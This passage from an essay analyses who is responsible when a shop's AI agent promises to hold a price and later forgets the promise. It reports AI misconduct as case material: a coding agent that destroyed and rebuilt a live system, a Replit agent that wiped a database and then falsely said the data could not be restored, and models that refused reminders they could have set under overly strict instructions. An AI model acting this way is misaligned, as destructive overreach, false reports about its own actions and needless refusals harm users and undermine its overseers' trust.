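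In Dana's case, the model wrote "until Friday" and the software passed it on without checking whether anything could hold the price. On Thursday, the software began a session without looking for open promises. Burgess calls this software the focal point for responsibility, as a proxy for the intentions of its author or designer, and gives its owner the ultimate responsibility. This helpfully puts responsibility where the records are. It is less helpful when a vendor designed the software and the shop owns it, because Burgess doesn't say how the two should divide the work of keeping the records.

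The Downstream Principle also has a problem when it reaches the end user, Dana. Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for using the service at all, and thinks she takes on responsibility for using it safely when she accepts the terms and conditions. The principle makes sense when the receiver can inspect what it receives. The software can test a model's reply or consult a second store, but Dana can't test whether a price hold exists. Burgess himself says the software should shield the end user from harm. A better version of the principle would stop passing responsibility downstream at the last party who could have checked, which here is the shop.

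Burgess is writing about causal control, so his basic rule may be compatible with ordinary cases of speaking for others. A spokesperson can commit a city council to paying for a bus station without controlling the council's money. Burgess's door handle example suggests how a shop could be committed by its agent's answers. By putting an agent on its website to answer questions about prices, the shop signals that customers can use the answers.

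### Governing records and sequences

Someone who checked the shop's agent one message at a time might find nothing wrong. The offer to hold a price was reasonable, and Thursday's quote matched the price list. Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, argues that this is a general weakness of rules for AI. Let C(a) be true if a single action a meets the rules, and let V(T) be true if a whole sequence of actions T has an impermissible result. The trouble arises when there is a sequence T = (a₁, …, aₙ) such that

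C(aᵢ) is true for every i, and V(T) is also true.

Stewart illustrates this with a hiring process in three stages. At each stage, a protected group passes at 80% of the majority's rate, which just meets the standard. Over the whole process, the group's relative pass rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, far below the standard.

Stewart therefore wants regulators to examine plans, chains of delegation, stored memories and whole sequences of actions, as well as single decisions. Dana's case supports him only if the shop could have kept Monday's promise. If the shop had no way to hold the price, the agent was already wrong to promise it on Monday, and checking that one message against the agent's tools would have caught the mistake. Stewart also worries that nobody will be accountable for a harm that no single decision produced. That seems too pessimistic here, because somebody decided that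 Thursday's session would start without any memory of Monday's.

To check sequences, a shop needs records that contain more than a sentence about a raincoat. Ding and colleagues represent each stored item as

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩,

and say that most memory systems explicitly represent only the first field. For Dana's price, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| v, value | This raincoat at Monday's price until Friday |
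| a, authority | The shop's rule that allows week-long price holds |
| c, scope | Dana's account and this coat only |
| m, how it may change | Locked, unless Dana releases the shop |
| p, provenance | Monday's chat |
| r, recovery handle | Links to every quote or order that used the entry |
| k, type | Commitment to carry out, not just information |
| τ, time | When the agent made the entry |

If the agent recorded the wrong coat, the recovery handle lets the shop find every quote it needs to correct. Yet of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored items and only 27 with undoing the effects of a bad one.

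A record also needs somebody to look after it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The monitoring system, not the agent, would record what the agent did. This would help Dana, but the proposal would also need to cover open price holds. If the shop's agent expired on Wednesday, its holds would need a new owner before it stopped.

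### Many hands, and the nearest pair

A manager wrote the agent's instructions, an engineer left out the memory store to save money, a vendor supplied the software and a developer trained the model. Each of them may have acted reasonably with the information they had. Political philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single party in the AI supply chain fully understands how the system works. The people who use a system know best what they want it for, but they may not know about limits that arose earlier in the chain.

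The shop can manage the problem internally, because a company can make decisions, owe a duty even if no employee did anything wrong, and give somebody the job of carrying it out. But the supply chain as a whole isn't an agent, so it can't owe Dana anything, and the companies in it have to divide the work by contract. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some of these businesses fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. Regulators may publish model contract terms, but these would be voluntary, and it is unclear whether they would get information to the people who need it.

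Responsibility can also fall on the person closest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system they could barely control. Medsker and Virmani give an example from Amazon. Its coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of fixing a fault in it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

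They add that people in this position also do much of the unnoticed corrective work that makes automated systems look reliable. At Dana's shop, this person might be the assistant who searches old chats whenever a customer mentions a discount. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, which is about duties to rescue, argues that people who don't do their part wrong both those who needed help and those who have to make up for it. Similarly, a shop that failed to keep adequate records would wrong both Dana and its assistant.

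*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses Elish's phrase for a different danger, in which people treat the AI system as the decision-maker and assign accountability to a subject that doesn't exist. The paper would place responsibility entirely on the humans who configure the system. It is right to reject the excuse that the AI decided, but "the humans who configure" could easily mean the engineer rather than the company that told her to save money.

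It is therefore fair to assign a person to check the agent's promises only if that person can do it. Medsker and Virmani say that a reviewer needs the relevant information, enough time to assess it, and authority that the system enforces. The shop assistant would need to see Monday's chat, have time to read it before ringing up the coat, and be able to change the price.

### Customers who don't want to be remembered

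Some customers would prefer the shop to forget them. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents in which 146 people had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted these disclosures into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, are not on the usual lists of sensitive data. People often needed the system to use the information at the time and objected only to the system keeping it.

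Existing controls don't handle this distinction well. Switching memory off loses everything, and a temporary chat works only if the customer chooses it before she starts typing. Asking her about each fact would give her more control, but Frazier and Joseph expect people would soon tire of the questions and share everything by default.

Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a filter that keeps conversations out of memory if they contain categories the user chose in advance. Fifteen participants who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. But FENCE excludes whole conversations unless the user makes an exception. If Dana had chosen a category that covered her allergy, FENCE would have kept the price promise out of memory too.

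A wish to be forgotten should change how the shop remembers, but, like a request for deletion, it doesn't automatically release the shop from its promise. If Dana wants the shop to keep nothing, the agent can give her a code and explain that she will need to bring it back. She then knowingly takes on the job of retrieval, and the shop still has to accept the code.

### When a warning replaces the work

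Businesses may be tempted to publish a warning instead of building a reliable record, because a warning costs less. A good warning is still useful. If the agent tells Dana, before she decides anything, that it can't hold prices and won't remember the chat, she can buy the coat now or accept the risk. Nobody has misled her, and nobody has made a promise that needs to be remembered.

A line at the bottom of the chat window that reads "AI can make mistakes" does much less. It leaves out what the agent will forget and when, and a customer who has just read "I'll hold that price until Friday" will reasonably give more weight to that specific promise. A general warning also can't cancel a promise that the shop has authorised. Burgess notes that people often accept terms and conditions with little thought and then forget them, so it is rather unfair for a shop to excuse its own forgetting by relying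 on Dana's memory of its terms.

If every shop protected itself by having its agent promise nothing, customers would lose useful commitments. Dana, for example, couldn't get a price hold even from a shop that could easily record one. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, strict instructions not to overpromise led models to refuse reminders they could have set.

### What is left for the agent

The agent can do several of these jobs within a single session, without remembering anything from an earlier day, so statelessness is no excuse for neglecting them. On Monday, it can check its tools before it offers to hold a price, save the promise in the same turn, and tell Dana if the save fails. If AI systems can have obligations, being honest about their limits may well be one. If they can't, the same standards still apply to the shop when it chooses an agent and to the developer when it trains one.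 Tang and colleagues conclude that the model itself would have to change, because better instructions didn't reliably get models to use a scheduler.

The agent should also be careful about what it says of its own past. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that regulators should rely on records that the surrounding software captures as events happen, rather than on agents' explanations of themselves. Medsker and Virmani describe a coding agent on the Replit platform that wiped a database and then wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore the data. On Thursday, Dana's agent shouldn't claim that nobody promised her anything, because it has no evidence of that. It can say that it has no record of earlier chats and ask whether someone quoted her a price.

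Suppose she then pastes in Monday's conversation, so the promise is now in the agent's input. Customers can forge transcripts, so the agent may need to check this one against the shop's log or pass it to an employee who can. But if the agent simply repeats the higher price, its lack of memory is no longer an excuse.
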